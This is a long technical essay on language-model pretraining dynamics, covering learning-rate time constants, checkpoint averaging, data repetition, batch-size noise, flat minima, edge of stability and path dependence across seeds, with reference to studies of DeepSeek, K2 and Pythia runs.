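In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last full time constant covers the final 13.6T tokens, or 30% of the training data. It begins at about 31.4T tokens, when the learning rate is still at 83% of its peak. From then on, properties of the network that settle slowly lag behind their targets.

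Weight norms can lag far behind their equilibrium. In Kosson and colleagues' formula, the equilibrium squared length of a weight vector is proportional to the learning rate, so it falls to a tenth of its earlier value during DeepSeek's decay. Applying the formula to the actual schedule gives a final squared length of about 42% of its earlier value, about four times the new equilibrium. The 42% is approximate because the formula assumes AdamW and purely random updates, but a run like this clearly doesn't have time to reach the new equilibrium.

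The K2 Team planned to decay K2-V2's learning rate to zero. Once it fell below $1.5\times10^{-6}$, 1% of its peak, the overall norm of the parameters stopped changing, and the team suspected that the updates had become too small for the numerical precision. They held the learning rate at that floor instead, and the norm kept drifting downwards. At the floor, one time constant is about 13 million steps, more than ten times the length of the run. Seen alone, the flat curve from the original schedule could have been mistaken for equilibrium.

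The choice of basin can freeze too. In the earlier pair of basins, one has 10% lower curvature in 1,000 directions. If the sharper basin has a loss lower by $20T$, where $T$ is the temperature at the peak learning rate, the flatter basin is favoured by about $e^{33}$ to 1 at that temperature. Cutting the temperature tenfold makes the same difference in loss count ten times as much, so the sharper basin is then favoured by about $e^{147}$ to 1. But the cut also multiplies the exponent in the crossing time by ten, so a run that had settled in the flatter basin would almost certainly stay there.

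So even if a run reached global equilibrium at its peak learning rate, its final basin would depend on the temperature at which it stopped crossing between basins, not on its final settings. This slightly strengthens the argument about goals, because flatness matters more at high temperature. It also makes the final basin harder to predict, because runs stop crossing different barriers at different temperatures.

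### Averaging checkpoints instead

Five of the six K2-Horizon models end pretraining at their peak learning rate. The K2 Team then averages the weights of the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model), which *K2-Horizon* calls an implicit decay. The team averages four checkpoints 1,500 steps apart for the 375B model, and six checkpoints 5,000 steps apart for the 32B and 36B-A4B models.

Averaging removes noise only in directions where the checkpoints are far enough apart for their noise to be independent. In a direction with a time constant of $t$ steps, the noise in two checkpoints $s$ steps apart has a correlation of $e^{-s/t}$. In a steep direction with $t=100$, the 375B model's four checkpoints are practically independent, and averaging cuts the variance to a quarter. In a completely flat direction, where $t$ is about 97,800, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is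 0.985, and averaging reduces the variance by only 2%. The averaged model is therefore closer to the valley floor than the individual checkpoints are, but at about the same place along it.

This recipe is more convenient than cosine decay for testing the equilibrium theory. After warmup, the temperature setting stays constant throughout pretraining (apart from a second warmup in the 375B model), so the model has a fixed equilibrium to approach as long as the data stay the same. The 3.7B model spends about 26 time constants at this constant setting.

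These five models still go through a learning rate decay, but it happens in mid-training, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully selected data. Mid-training starts from the averaged checkpoint. The learning rate first rises back to its peak, then falls to a tenth of that over about 1.1T tokens.

### When the data change during training

A stationary distribution belongs to a particular loss, and the loss depends on the data. Developers change both during training.

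The 375B K2-Horizon model trained on one mixture of data for 210,000 steps. The team then raised the share of web text and replaced some source code with text that reasons about code. They also reset the optimizer's running averages and warmed the learning rate up again. The second phase lasted 240,000 steps, or about 2.5 time constants. At the end of it, the weights from the first phase still directly contributed about 9% of the final weights, and their indirect influence could be much larger.

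The loss in that second phase also rules out equilibrium in function space. It averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, had fallen to 1.01 by step 50,000, and averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. The mixture and learning rate stayed the same for almost two time constants between the last two figures, yet the model was still improving, so its outputs were still changing. I think this is stronger evidence than any count of time constants, because it bears directly on whether training had finished at those settings.

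DeepSeek changes the task in other ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training sequences grew from 4,000 tokens to a million, and partway through the run the model switched from dense attention to sparse attention, which uses only part of the context. When the learning rate began to decay, DeepSeek also cut the weight on an extra objective, predicting more than one token ahead, from 0.3 to 0.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from sequences of 64,000 tokens to a million at 34T tokens, when less than one time constant of the run remained.

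Late in training, consistent gradients from new data can change a model's behavior long before the old weights have decayed. K2-V2's mid-training used 2.7T tokens at no more than a tenth of the earlier peak learning rate, which amounts to less than a tenth of a time constant if the weight decay stayed at 0.05. Yet the K2 Team reports that training on synthetic reasoning text at this stage "drastically alters model behavior".

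Developers also intervene when training goes wrong. In the 375B K2-Horizon run, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, discarding up to 4,217 steps at once, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike in the loss. Rolling back after a spike interferes with the noisy process, although a spike isn't necessarily the kind of climb that takes a run over a barrier. DeepSeek, by contrast, reports no instability in the V4.1-Flash run.

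### What settles after a cut in the learning rate

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, found that the relative sizes of a weight matrix's singular values do seem to settle during pretraining. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. They divided each singular value by the sum for its matrix and tracked the results through the training of two GPT-2 models (124 and 355 million parameters) and two LLaMA models (0.5 and 2 billion).

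The relative sizes came close to their final values early in training, when the weights were still far from theirs. In GPT-2 Small, the relative sizes changed by up to about $10^{-2}$ per step during the first 1,000 steps, as the loss fell from about 10 to about 4. The change per step then dropped to about $10^{-4}$, and the loss fell much more slowly.

In another GPT-2 Small run, Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at step 10,200 and again at step 15,300. After each cut, the change per step dropped sharply and the loss began to fall again. They describe this as the model leaving one "quasi-equilibrium" and settling into another. When the learning rate fell continuously, the change per step fell with it. Under a cosine schedule, they describe a dynamic stability instead of a static equilibrium.

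This result is consistent with a target that moves with the learning rate, and the renewed fall in the loss shows that the model had not reached its lowest achievable loss. The result is weak evidence of equilibrium in any stronger sense, because a tenfold cut in the learning rate makes each update about ten times smaller, so the change per step would drop even if nothing had settled. Singular values also don't show which directions a matrix stretches, so two networks with identical singular values can compute very different functions.

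The accompanying theory covers full-batch gradient descent on a small one-layer model, so it doesn't involve gradient noise. It attributes the stability to growing weight norms, because an update of a given size changes the relative sizes of the weights less as their norms grow. The run with weight decay also showed larger changes per step than the run without it but ended at a lower loss, so a steadier spectrum is not a sign that a model is closer to its best solution.

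### How often models see the same text

The comparison with image classifiers assumes that language models see their data only once or a few times. This is roughly right, but many runs are not strictly single-pass.

K2-V2 is the best-documented case. The K2 Team removed duplicate web pages, then repeated those that had been duplicated most. Pages with two to five copies got a sampling weight of 3, and the weight rose in steps to 10 for pages with more than a thousand copies. Web pages with at least two copies, including versions with added questions and answers, made up about 49% of the training mix. If a page with weight 1 appears about once, roughly half of the training text consists of documents that appear at least three times.

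Text can also recur in altered form. K2-V2's training data included some web pages both in their original form and with questions and answers attached, and the same collection of code in three arrangements. DeepSeek removed some model-written text and machine translations from the corpus for V4.1-Flash because it regards them as "implicit duplication". In its report, DeepSeek mentions that different parts of the corpus have epoch counts, but doesn't give them.

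Developers have reason to repeat data more as they run short of fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They measured the value of repetition by asking how much fresh text would have lowered the loss on held-out text by the same amount. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. As the number of epochs grew, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, and it reached one half after

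$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D$ is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and $N$ the number of parameters. That is about four or five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten with 300.

The formula would give 13 epochs for K2-Horizon's 32B model, which had about 680 tokens per parameter, but this is a guess because the model is about 90 times larger than any used to derive the formula. Chai and Xiong cite three studies with different results. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeating data for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using fresh data. Lovelace and colleagues (2026) recommend fewer epochs when a lot of computing power is available. Qin and colleagues found that repetition becomes less effective as tokens per parameter increase, which is the opposite of Chai and Xiong's own result.

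The studies disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text the same, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the unique text grew with the model. All these figures are far below the hundreds of epochs common for image classifiers.

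### Whether more epochs would bring equilibrium nearer

Extra epochs add steps, and the formulas for the time constants apply equally to steps on new and repeated text. A second pass through the 45T tokens DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, at the peak learning rate, would have added almost 12 time constants. Developers who adjust weight decay to the length of the run, as the K2 Team does, would gain fewer. Several extra epochs would make little difference to the slow drift along minima if the sum of $\eta^2$ is the right measure, because reaching a sum of 1 at the peak rate would take about 33 passes through the corpus.

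Repeating data also changes which equilibrium the run approaches. In the first epoch, the average update improves predictions of text in general. In later epochs, the network can also lower its loss by memorizing, which weakens the gradient noise and so lowers the temperature even at the same learning rate. More epochs would then bring the run closer to an equilibrium, but one with weaker noise and for the loss on the repeated data.

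Chai and Xiong's results show that the difference can be large. Among the runs with repetition that they could compare with a single epoch on the same training text, the extra steps left about a quarter with a higher loss on held-out text.

The order of the repeats also affected the loss, which rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte when runs repeated each part of the text several times before moving to the next, compared with runs that saw every token equally often but spread the repeats out. A run that keeps returning to the whole corpus has some chance of approaching a single target, but when a run finishes each part before starting the next, its target changes each time, and the most recent text can have an outsized effect on the final model.

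## Whether single-pass training favours flat regions, and whether noise is the cause

Published training settings suggest that a language model can reach local equilibrium during pretraining, but they can't show whether gradient noise changes what the model learns. Training the same network at several noise levels and comparing the results is a more direct test. Batch size is a convenient way to vary the noise because changing it doesn't change the average gradient.

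### Fresh data and repeated data

Vyas and colleagues ran this experiment on three networks. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-5m, which contains five million artificial images modelled on CIFAR-10. They trained ConvNeXt-T, a more recent classifier, on ImageNet photographs, and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text from the C4 corpus. They trained each network once on fresh data and once on a small subset used repeatedly (50,000 artificial images, 128,000 photographs or about 100 million tokens). ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so they imitated one with 10 epochs of randomly cropped and flipped photographs.

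They compared runs after equal numbers of steps, because at equal amounts of data a small-batch run has taken many more steps, which can hide any harm or benefit from the noise itself. On CIFAR-5m, for example, large batches did better than small ones after the same number of steps but worse after the same number of images.

Large-batch runs improved faster than small-batch runs at first. When the data repeated, they later levelled off at a higher loss than the small-batch runs, but with fresh data they stayed ahead throughout.

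The repeated-data result is weaker evidence for flat minima than it may seem. After the same number of steps, a run with batches eight times as large has made eight times as many passes through the subset, so it has had more opportunity to memorize it. For GPT-2-small, the curves show the best loss so far, so later overfitting doesn't raise the large-batch curves. Even so, the experiment compares losses rather than curvatures, so small batches could have reached a lower loss for a reason unrelated to flatness.

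A bias in the training method can lower test loss even when every example is new and there is no gap between training and test performance to close. In single-pass training on CIFAR-5m, a little weight decay lowered the test loss, but the bias from noise, if there was any, did not.

### Where the noisy runs go

Less noise gave a lower loss on fresh data, which has two possible explanations. The runs with less noise may have reached a better region that noisier runs can't get to, or both kinds of run may have followed the golden path, with noise only raising the loss along the way.

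To decide between these, Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size partway through training. One GPT-2-small run used batches of 64 sequences for the first 2,880 of its 4,800 steps, then batches of 512. Its loss dropped sharply at the switch and then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, but some steps behind. ResNet-18 showed the same effect without the delay. Switching GPT-2-small from large batches to small ones after 960 steps raised its loss at once, and the loss then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

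They also compared the networks' outputs, because two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one network gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. For GPT-2-small, they averaged the distance over 32,000 test sequences and three pairs of random seeds.

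After switching from small to large batches, a model was about as far from a large-batch model with the same loss as two large-batch models were from each other. A model that continued with small batches was further from the large-batch model. The same held for ResNet-18, which trained with batches of 32 for 1,500 steps and batches of 512 for the remaining 10,500. In another image test, all runs started from identical weights so that differences between random starts couldn't mask an effect of noise, and the distances still matched.

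This is good evidence that early noise didn't send these networks somewhere obviously different. But the average distance between pairs of runs can stay the same even when noise changes the odds of reaching each basin. Suppose large-batch runs end in basin A half the time and basin B half the time, while early noise sends every run to A. Two large-batch runs would be in different basins half the time, and so would a formerly noisy run and a large-batch run. The average distance would be the same for both kinds of pair, although noise had completely decided the basin. Comparing formerly noisy runs with each other would reveal the effect, because they would be unusually similar.

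The language-model runs were also short. Their learning rate was constant at $6\times10^{-4}$, so the sum of $\eta^2$ over 4,800 steps is about 0.0017, a thirteenth of the figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. There was no weight decay, so directions with a curvature below about 0.35 did not complete one time constant. These experiments can rule out a large, quick effect of noise on predictions, but a slow drift along the valley floor would hardly have begun.

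Vyas and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to the functions that noisy and quiet runs learn, which they claim are similar. They don't claim that the runs end up with similar weights. They cite theoretical work by Smith and colleagues (2021), in which finite step sizes bias training towards small gradients even in a single epoch, but Vyas and colleagues saw no sign of a comparable effect on the function their own networks learned.

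### Wider basins at higher noise

Zhou and colleagues trained for longer and examined the loss landscape directly. They trained LLaMA-type language models with 93 and 170 million parameters on 50 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. In the main comparison, they trained the larger model for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens.

The learning rate was $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, and the weight decay was 0.1, so each run lasted two time constants. Although the models are tiny by current standards, the sum of $\eta^2$, which matters for slow drift, was about 0.02, close to that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining run.

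At the end of each run, Zhou and colleagues moved the parameters back and forth along a random direction and recorded the loss. Large batches reached a lower minimum loss than small batches, but with small batches the loss rose more slowly on either side of the minimum. They conclude that noise determines whether training favours deep basins or wide ones, and they explain this with the free-energy formula, which gives flatness more weight at higher temperature.

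The wider curves suggest that single-pass training is biased towards flat regions, and that the bias depends on batch size. But noise may not be the whole cause. After 20,480 steps, the run with the largest batches had processed about 160 billion tokens and the one with the smallest about 10 billion. The networks were therefore at different stages of learning, and curvature can change as a network learns.

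The measurement also doesn't match the theory very closely. The average curvature along random directions depends on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, whereas the free energy contains the sum of their logarithms. A basin with curvatures 1 and 1 and another with curvatures 1.9 and 0.1 look equally wide on average in random slices, but the second has 2.3 times the volume. A perturbation of fixed size is also relatively smaller for a network with larger weights, so such a network can look flatter without behaving any differently.

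Another experiment bears on whether the runs really settled into one basin rather than another. Training began with batches of 0.49 million tokens, and the batch size then doubled or quadrupled at various points. All the runs with the same final batch size ended up on the same loss curve, no matter when the batch size changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't fully explain this, and that it relies on strong assumptions such as an infinitely small learning rate.

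If small batches had instead put the run in a wide, shallow basin with substantial barriers around it, enlarging the batch would trap it there, as would cutting the learning rate. Its loss should then stay higher than that of a run that had used large batches from the start.

In the other experiment, the runs changed settings after 10 billion tokens. Three of them cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, by a factor of 16. One divided the learning rate by 16, one multiplied the batch size by 16, and one divided the learning rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. Their loss curves were nearly identical. A run that divided the learning rate by four and kept the batch size fixed, cutting $\eta/B$ only by a factor of four, had a different curve. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation that $\eta/B$ governs late training.

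It does support their model of the noise, but it isn't evidence about basins. For a given number of tokens, the sum of the learning rates over all steps is

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\times\text{tokens}.$$

After the same number of tokens, runs with equal $\eta/B$ therefore have the same temperature and have taken downhill steps of the same total length. In the continuous approximation, they should follow the same curve in any landscape, including one with a single valley.

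### A river through a valley

A simpler account fits most of these results. Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced a "river-valley" picture of the loss landscape to explain why a particular learning-rate schedule works well. The valley has steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Noise bounces a run from side to side, while the slope slowly carries it along the floor.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement*, describe the same division. Runs oscillate quickly along a few sharp, high-curvature directions without lowering the loss much. Most directions are nearly flat or curve slightly downwards, and slow progress along these accounts for most of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues therefore modified two optimizers, Muon and SOAP, to use larger steps and different damping along the flat directions. The modified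 versions reached a lower loss in language models with 130 million to 1.3 billion parameters, as expected if progress along flat directions limits how fast the loss falls.

However, following a flat direction does not necessarily lead to a flatter region, because the valley can narrow along the river as easily as it can widen.

The simplest version of the picture has two parameters and the loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12hx^2-gy.$$

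The valley runs along $y$, and its floor falls with slope $g$. With plain SGD and noise proportional to curvature, as for a well-calibrated model, a run stays on average $\eta h/(4B)$ above the floor. It moves $\eta g$ along the floor at each step, whatever the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the average height above the floor to a quarter, and the excess decays with a time constant of $1/(2\eta h)$ steps, which is 50 steps for $\eta=0.001$ and $h=10$. A few hundred steps after the increase, the run is in the same place as one that used the larger batch size from the start, because both have travelled equally far along the floor.

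This also explains why it is better to enlarge the batch late in training. Suppose there is enough data for 16,000 small batches. If every batch is four times as large, the run takes 4,000 steps. If the batch size instead quadruples after three quarters of the data, the run takes 13,000 steps, travels more than three times as far along the floor, and still has the lower noise at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that late increases worked best for a fixed number of tokens. Their run that increased the batch size in stages to 7.8 million tokens reached nearly the same loss as a run that used 7.8 million throughout, with about a quarter as much data.

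The example doesn't explain why GPT-2-small was some steps behind after its switch while ResNet-18 wasn't. The reason may be that they used different optimizers. GPT-2-small trained with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Noise makes those gradients larger, so it can shorten the steps along the floor. ResNet-18 trained with SGD, which doesn't scale its steps this way.

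Merging curves also appear in much larger runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, report them in language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Three of the authors also worked on the study of wide and deep basins. This time they explain the merging with a linear regression model, which has just one valley. Its loss above the minimum is, up to constant factors,

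$$t^{-s}+\eta\sigma^2\int_0^t\frac{(t-u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}}{b(u)}\,du.$$

Here $t$ is training time, with one unit equal to $1/\eta$ steps, $b(u)$ is the batch size at time $u$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random errors in the data. The exponent $s$ is larger for easier tasks, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the curvatures decrease from the sharpest direction to the shallowest.

The first term is the progress training would make without noise, and it doesn't depend on the batch size. The second adds up the noise from every earlier moment, with less weight on older noise. If $\beta=1.5$, half the noise from a long small-batch phase has faded after 7 units of time, and nine tenths after about 1,000. The slow tail comes from shallow directions, which take longest to settle.

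So the loss curves can merge without any run moving between basins. The runs could still be in separate basins, since basins of the same depth and shape would give the same loss curve.

The river-valley example also doesn't explain the wider curves at small batch sizes. Its valley is equally wide everywhere, so noise raises a run above the floor without changing the curvature around it. In real landscapes, the width must vary. Small-batch runs may drift towards wider stretches of the valley, or they may look wider only because they have learned less. Measuring the curvature again after the loss curves have merged would help distinguish these explanations. If formerly noisy runs were still in wider regions at the same loss, noise would have had a lasting effect on them.

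### How to test for separate basins

A connectivity test would address the question about basins more directly. Take two trained networks with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and measure the loss at points on the straight line between them:

$$L\big((1-a)\,w_1+a\,w_2\big),\qquad 0\le a\le1.$$

If both networks are at about the same place along one quadratic valley and their noise is independent, the loss midway between them is only half as far above the valley floor as the loss at either network. If the loss instead peaks between them, the straight line connecting them leaves the valley.

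To isolate the effect of noise, researchers could copy one checkpoint, continue one copy with small batches and the other with large ones, and then train both with large batches until their losses match. As a control, they would need pairs of copies trained with large batches throughout but on differently ordered data. A hump in the loss between the two copies in the first kind of pair, but not the second, would suggest that noise had moved the network to a different region. Repeating this from many checkpoints would show whether noise changes the odds of reaching a region or only how far runs wander.

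A hump in the loss along the straight line between two networks wouldn't prove that they are in separate basins. A curved path of low loss might still connect them, or they might differ mainly in the order of their hidden units. Researchers would also have to compare how the networks behave, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. Zhou and colleagues report no connectivity test, and Vyas and colleagues left the comparison of weights for later work.

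### When the loss has stopped falling

In the river-valley picture, the slope of the valley floor mostly determines where training goes until the floor levels out, after which noise matters more. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies language models in that situation.

They couldn't reach it with natural text, so they generated simpler data. Some came from random grammars, some from hidden Markov models (which produce each token from an unseen state that changes at random), and some from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. For each source they could calculate the correct probability of every missing token, and therefore the lowest achievable loss. They trained models to fill in masked tokens for more than 30,000 steps, until the loss converged.

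Liu and colleagues then compared models with nearly the same loss. They trained one transformer with 235 million parameters normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks without raising its pretraining loss. Both reached a loss of 3.20 on the grammar data, but the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the other. Classifying parts of sentences from the models' internal representations was 55.7% accurate for the normal model and 50.2% for the other.

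Flatness also increased when ordinary training continued after the loss had converged. Accuracy on such tasks rose at the same time, by 1.6% on the grammar data and 4.0% on the hidden Markov data.

The theory behind this is that training drifts slowly along connected minima towards flatter ones. Liu and colleagues show that it applies to language modelling without artificial label noise, because text is already unpredictable enough. Flatness increased late in training even though their models had an unlimited supply of new text, so the increase doesn't require repeated data.

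The curvature fell as the theory predicts, but the experiments don't show whether batch noise was the cause. They varied training length, model size and the training objective, but these comparisons don't isolate batch noise. Other features of training with AdamW might also have lowered the curvature.

It is also doubtful that large language models reach this stage. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real large-scale data is computationally challenging. The loss of the 375B K2-Horizon model was still falling late in pretraining, which suggests that its valley floor still sloped downward.

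Even so, the study points to a gap in the evidence for the golden path. It shows that networks can make almost the same predictions during pretraining and still differ in how useful their representations are for other tasks. Two runs with matching predictions on test text could therefore differ in ways that appear only after further training or on unfamiliar inputs.

Liu and colleagues analyse a small theoretical example in which a one-layer transformer fills in a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The transformer can do this by counting brackets with two neurons, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both solutions fit the pretraining task perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution is one that counts, and that it also works on unbalanced sequences. Flatness therefore favours one solution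 over the other in this case, but the proof assumes that training has found the flattest solution and doesn't show how it would get there.

### Flatness from step size alone

Training can also avoid sharp regions simply because its step size is too large for their curvature. This requires no drift or barrier crossing, and training can be far from equilibrium.

In the earlier calculation of how runs settle within a valley, each step multiplied the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is more than 2, each step overshoots so far that the run ends up further away on the other side. A minimum is therefore stable only if its largest curvature satisfies

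$$\lambda_{\max}<\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$, the limit on curvature is 2,000. In a direction with curvature 3,000, the distance from the minimum doubles at every step, so it grows about a thousandfold in 10 steps. If the optimizer uses a preconditioner, the limit applies to the curvature after the preconditioner rescales it.

The step size keeps a run out of regions that are too sharp, even when every step uses all the data and there is no gradient noise. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically moves into sharper regions until the largest curvature is about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then hovers around that value. They called this the edge of stability. This limit on sharpness doesn't draw the run towards the flattest region available.

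Language models show signs of the same limit early in training. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest curvature jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. When they raised the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled. Higher peak rates generally worked best with a longer warmup, and over part of the range they tested, the best warmup length was proportional to the peak rate. One would expect these results if large steps are unstable until the run has left the sharpest regions.

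Batch noise is an unlikely cause of these early problems. The main warmup experiments used batches of 7.8 million tokens, the least noisy setting in the study, and the landscape became flatter early on with both large and small batches. The spikes also appeared with Muon, so they weren't specific to AdamW. But the experiments don't show that unstable steps made the landscape flatter, because the curvature might have fallen anyway as the network learned.

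Noise can tighten the limit. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, consider networks that can fit every training example exactly, with squared error as the loss. Gradient noise then vanishes at a minimum, grows in proportion to the loss around it, and is strongest in sharp directions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, a minimum can be stable for SGD only if

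$$\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\le\;\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}},$$

where $\mu_0$ measures how well the noise lines up with the sharp directions. In their experiments, values around 1 were typical. For 10,000 equally sharp directions, a batch size of 100 and $\mu_0=1$, each curvature can be at most $0.1/\eta$, a twentieth of what gradient descent without noise allows.

This was tested by letting full-batch gradient descent settle in a sharp minimum and then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable without noise, so only noise could drive the runs out. In the small-scale tests, 10 steps were enough to reach a region of high loss. A small random displacement raises the loss, which strengthens the noise and makes the next displacement larger. The usual formula for crossing a barrier leaves out this feedback when it treats the noise as constant.

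The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose noise persists at the minimum and isn't proportional to the remaining loss. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the noise is bounded and the step size is within the ordinary limit, noise can raise the expected loss at most linearly with time, not exponentially. For language-model pretraining, the limit from step size is therefore better supported than the stricter limit from noise.

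Training can thus have some bias towards flatness even if it never approaches its stationary distribution. This bias differs from a preference for volume. With $\eta=0.001$, a run can stay in a basin whose largest curvature is 1,900, but at 2,100 any displacement grows a thousandfold in about 73 steps. The same change in curvature makes the basin only 5% narrower in one direction in the volume formula.

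Volume can also favour one basin when stability favours neither. In the earlier pair of basins, the equilibrium odds overwhelmingly favoured the flatter one, but if all the curvatures in both are below the stability limit, the step size won't push a run out of either. Volume depends on proportional changes in every direction, so halving a curvature of 0.002 increases the volume by the same factor as halving one of 2,000, though only the second change is likely to affect stability.

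The sharpness limit also rises as the learning rate falls. A tenfold cut allows regions ten times as sharp, so a run can enter regions during the decay that it avoided at the peak rate. Among the regions flat enough for a run to stay in, stability doesn't favour the largest, and which one the run ends up in depends on the path it took.

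## What initialization and early training decide

If pretraining is too short for barrier crossings or slow drift to determine which region a run ends up in, the outcome depends on the run's initialization and what happened during training. Researchers can measure that dependence by repeating a run with one thing changed.

### Measuring path dependence

The basic experiment is to train models that differ only in their initial weights, the order of their data or the first stretch of data, and then compare them. How similar they are depends heavily on what one compares. The finished models almost always have different parameters but usually have very similar losses. They can behave alike on inputs like the training data and still differ on unfamiliar ones. Claims about goals are mostly claims about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so matching losses are weak evidence that two models have the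 same goals.

Comparing two seeds is not enough to test for equilibrium. (A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, usually both the initial weights and the data order.) Two independent draws from a single stationary distribution can differ as well. A better test is to train a network to step $k$, make several copies, and continue each copy on differently ordered data. Let $w_k$ be the weights at step $k$ and $Y$ some measured behaviour of the finished model. Then

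$$\rho_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid w_k]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

is the share of the variation in $Y$ that the weights at step $k$ already account for. If half of all checkpoints always lead to a score of 0.2 and the other half always lead to 0.4, $\rho_k=1$. If every checkpoint leads to either score with equal probability, $\rho_k=0$.

If a run reaches global equilibrium after step $k$, then $\rho_k=0$, because the probabilities no longer depend on $w_k$. But $\rho_k=0$ doesn't imply that the run reaches global equilibrium, because the share can also be zero at $k=0$ when events just after the start decide everything.

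### When a run settles on a region

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) copied an image classifier at step $k$ and trained the two copies to the end with different data orders and random image distortions. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the straight line between the finished networks. They counted the networks as linearly connected if the error along the line rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two networks.

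Of the networks copied at initialization, only the smallest, a handwritten-digit classifier called LeNet, passed. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made somewhat later in training stayed connected.

| Network | Data | Copies stay connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
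| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later in training have fewer steps left to move apart, which could explain the pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so that every copy trained for the full number of steps. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

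This is strong evidence that the weights of these networks don't reach global equilibrium. If they did, it wouldn't matter whether the copies came from step 0 or step 2,000, since both trained equally long afterwards. But copies from step 0 ended up in unconnected places, while copies from step 2,000 ended up in the same place. The noise was not especially weak either, since the original schedule keeps ResNet-20 at its peak learning rate for 30,000 steps after the copies stop separating.

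The region a model ended up in depended on both its initial weights and the noise in the first few percent of training. Copies with the same initial weights usually ended up in different regions.

Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of low error to still connect all of these networks, as earlier work had found. A run could in principle drift along such a path, but these runs didn't drift far enough for the timing of the copy to stop mattering.

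In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference can separate two runs by training two copies of ResNet-20 on the same batches in the same order and disturbing one copy once. Changing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. Small disturbances made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. By the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

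Reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other didn't lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers between them also had less similar internal representations. So the two runs probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found a lower barrier. A longer learning-rate warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive. Adam and weight decay, which are common in language-model training, made it more sensitive.

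If changing one weight out of more than 200,000 can change where a run ends up, no simple summary of the initial weights is likely to predict the outcome, and the start of training is much like a random draw. The odds of reaching each region need not match those of the stationary distribution, which depend on the region's free energy. Early in training, they depend on how often a nearly random network heads towards that region.

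Neither study copied a language model during pretraining, so neither shows when such a run settles on a region, or whether it settles only once. A language model keeps learning new things for hundreds of thousands of steps, and each thing it learns could have its own sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues disturbed language models during fine-tuning, the shorter training on a specific task that follows pretraining. For BERT, an older language model, earlier disturbances again produced higher barriers. More pretraining didn't always make fine-tuning less sensitive. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining, 2 million steps.

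### Language models with different seeds

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) present the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs. They trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and compared them with the originals. All runs used the same 300-billion-token corpus and took 143,000 steps. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

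Average scores were very consistent across runs of the same size. At each size, van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean, on tasks that the models could do better than chance. They found only two, both of 410-million-parameter models, and the loss had spiked in both. Linguistic information, such as parts of speech, appeared in the models' internal representations at about the same time and to about the same degree across runs.

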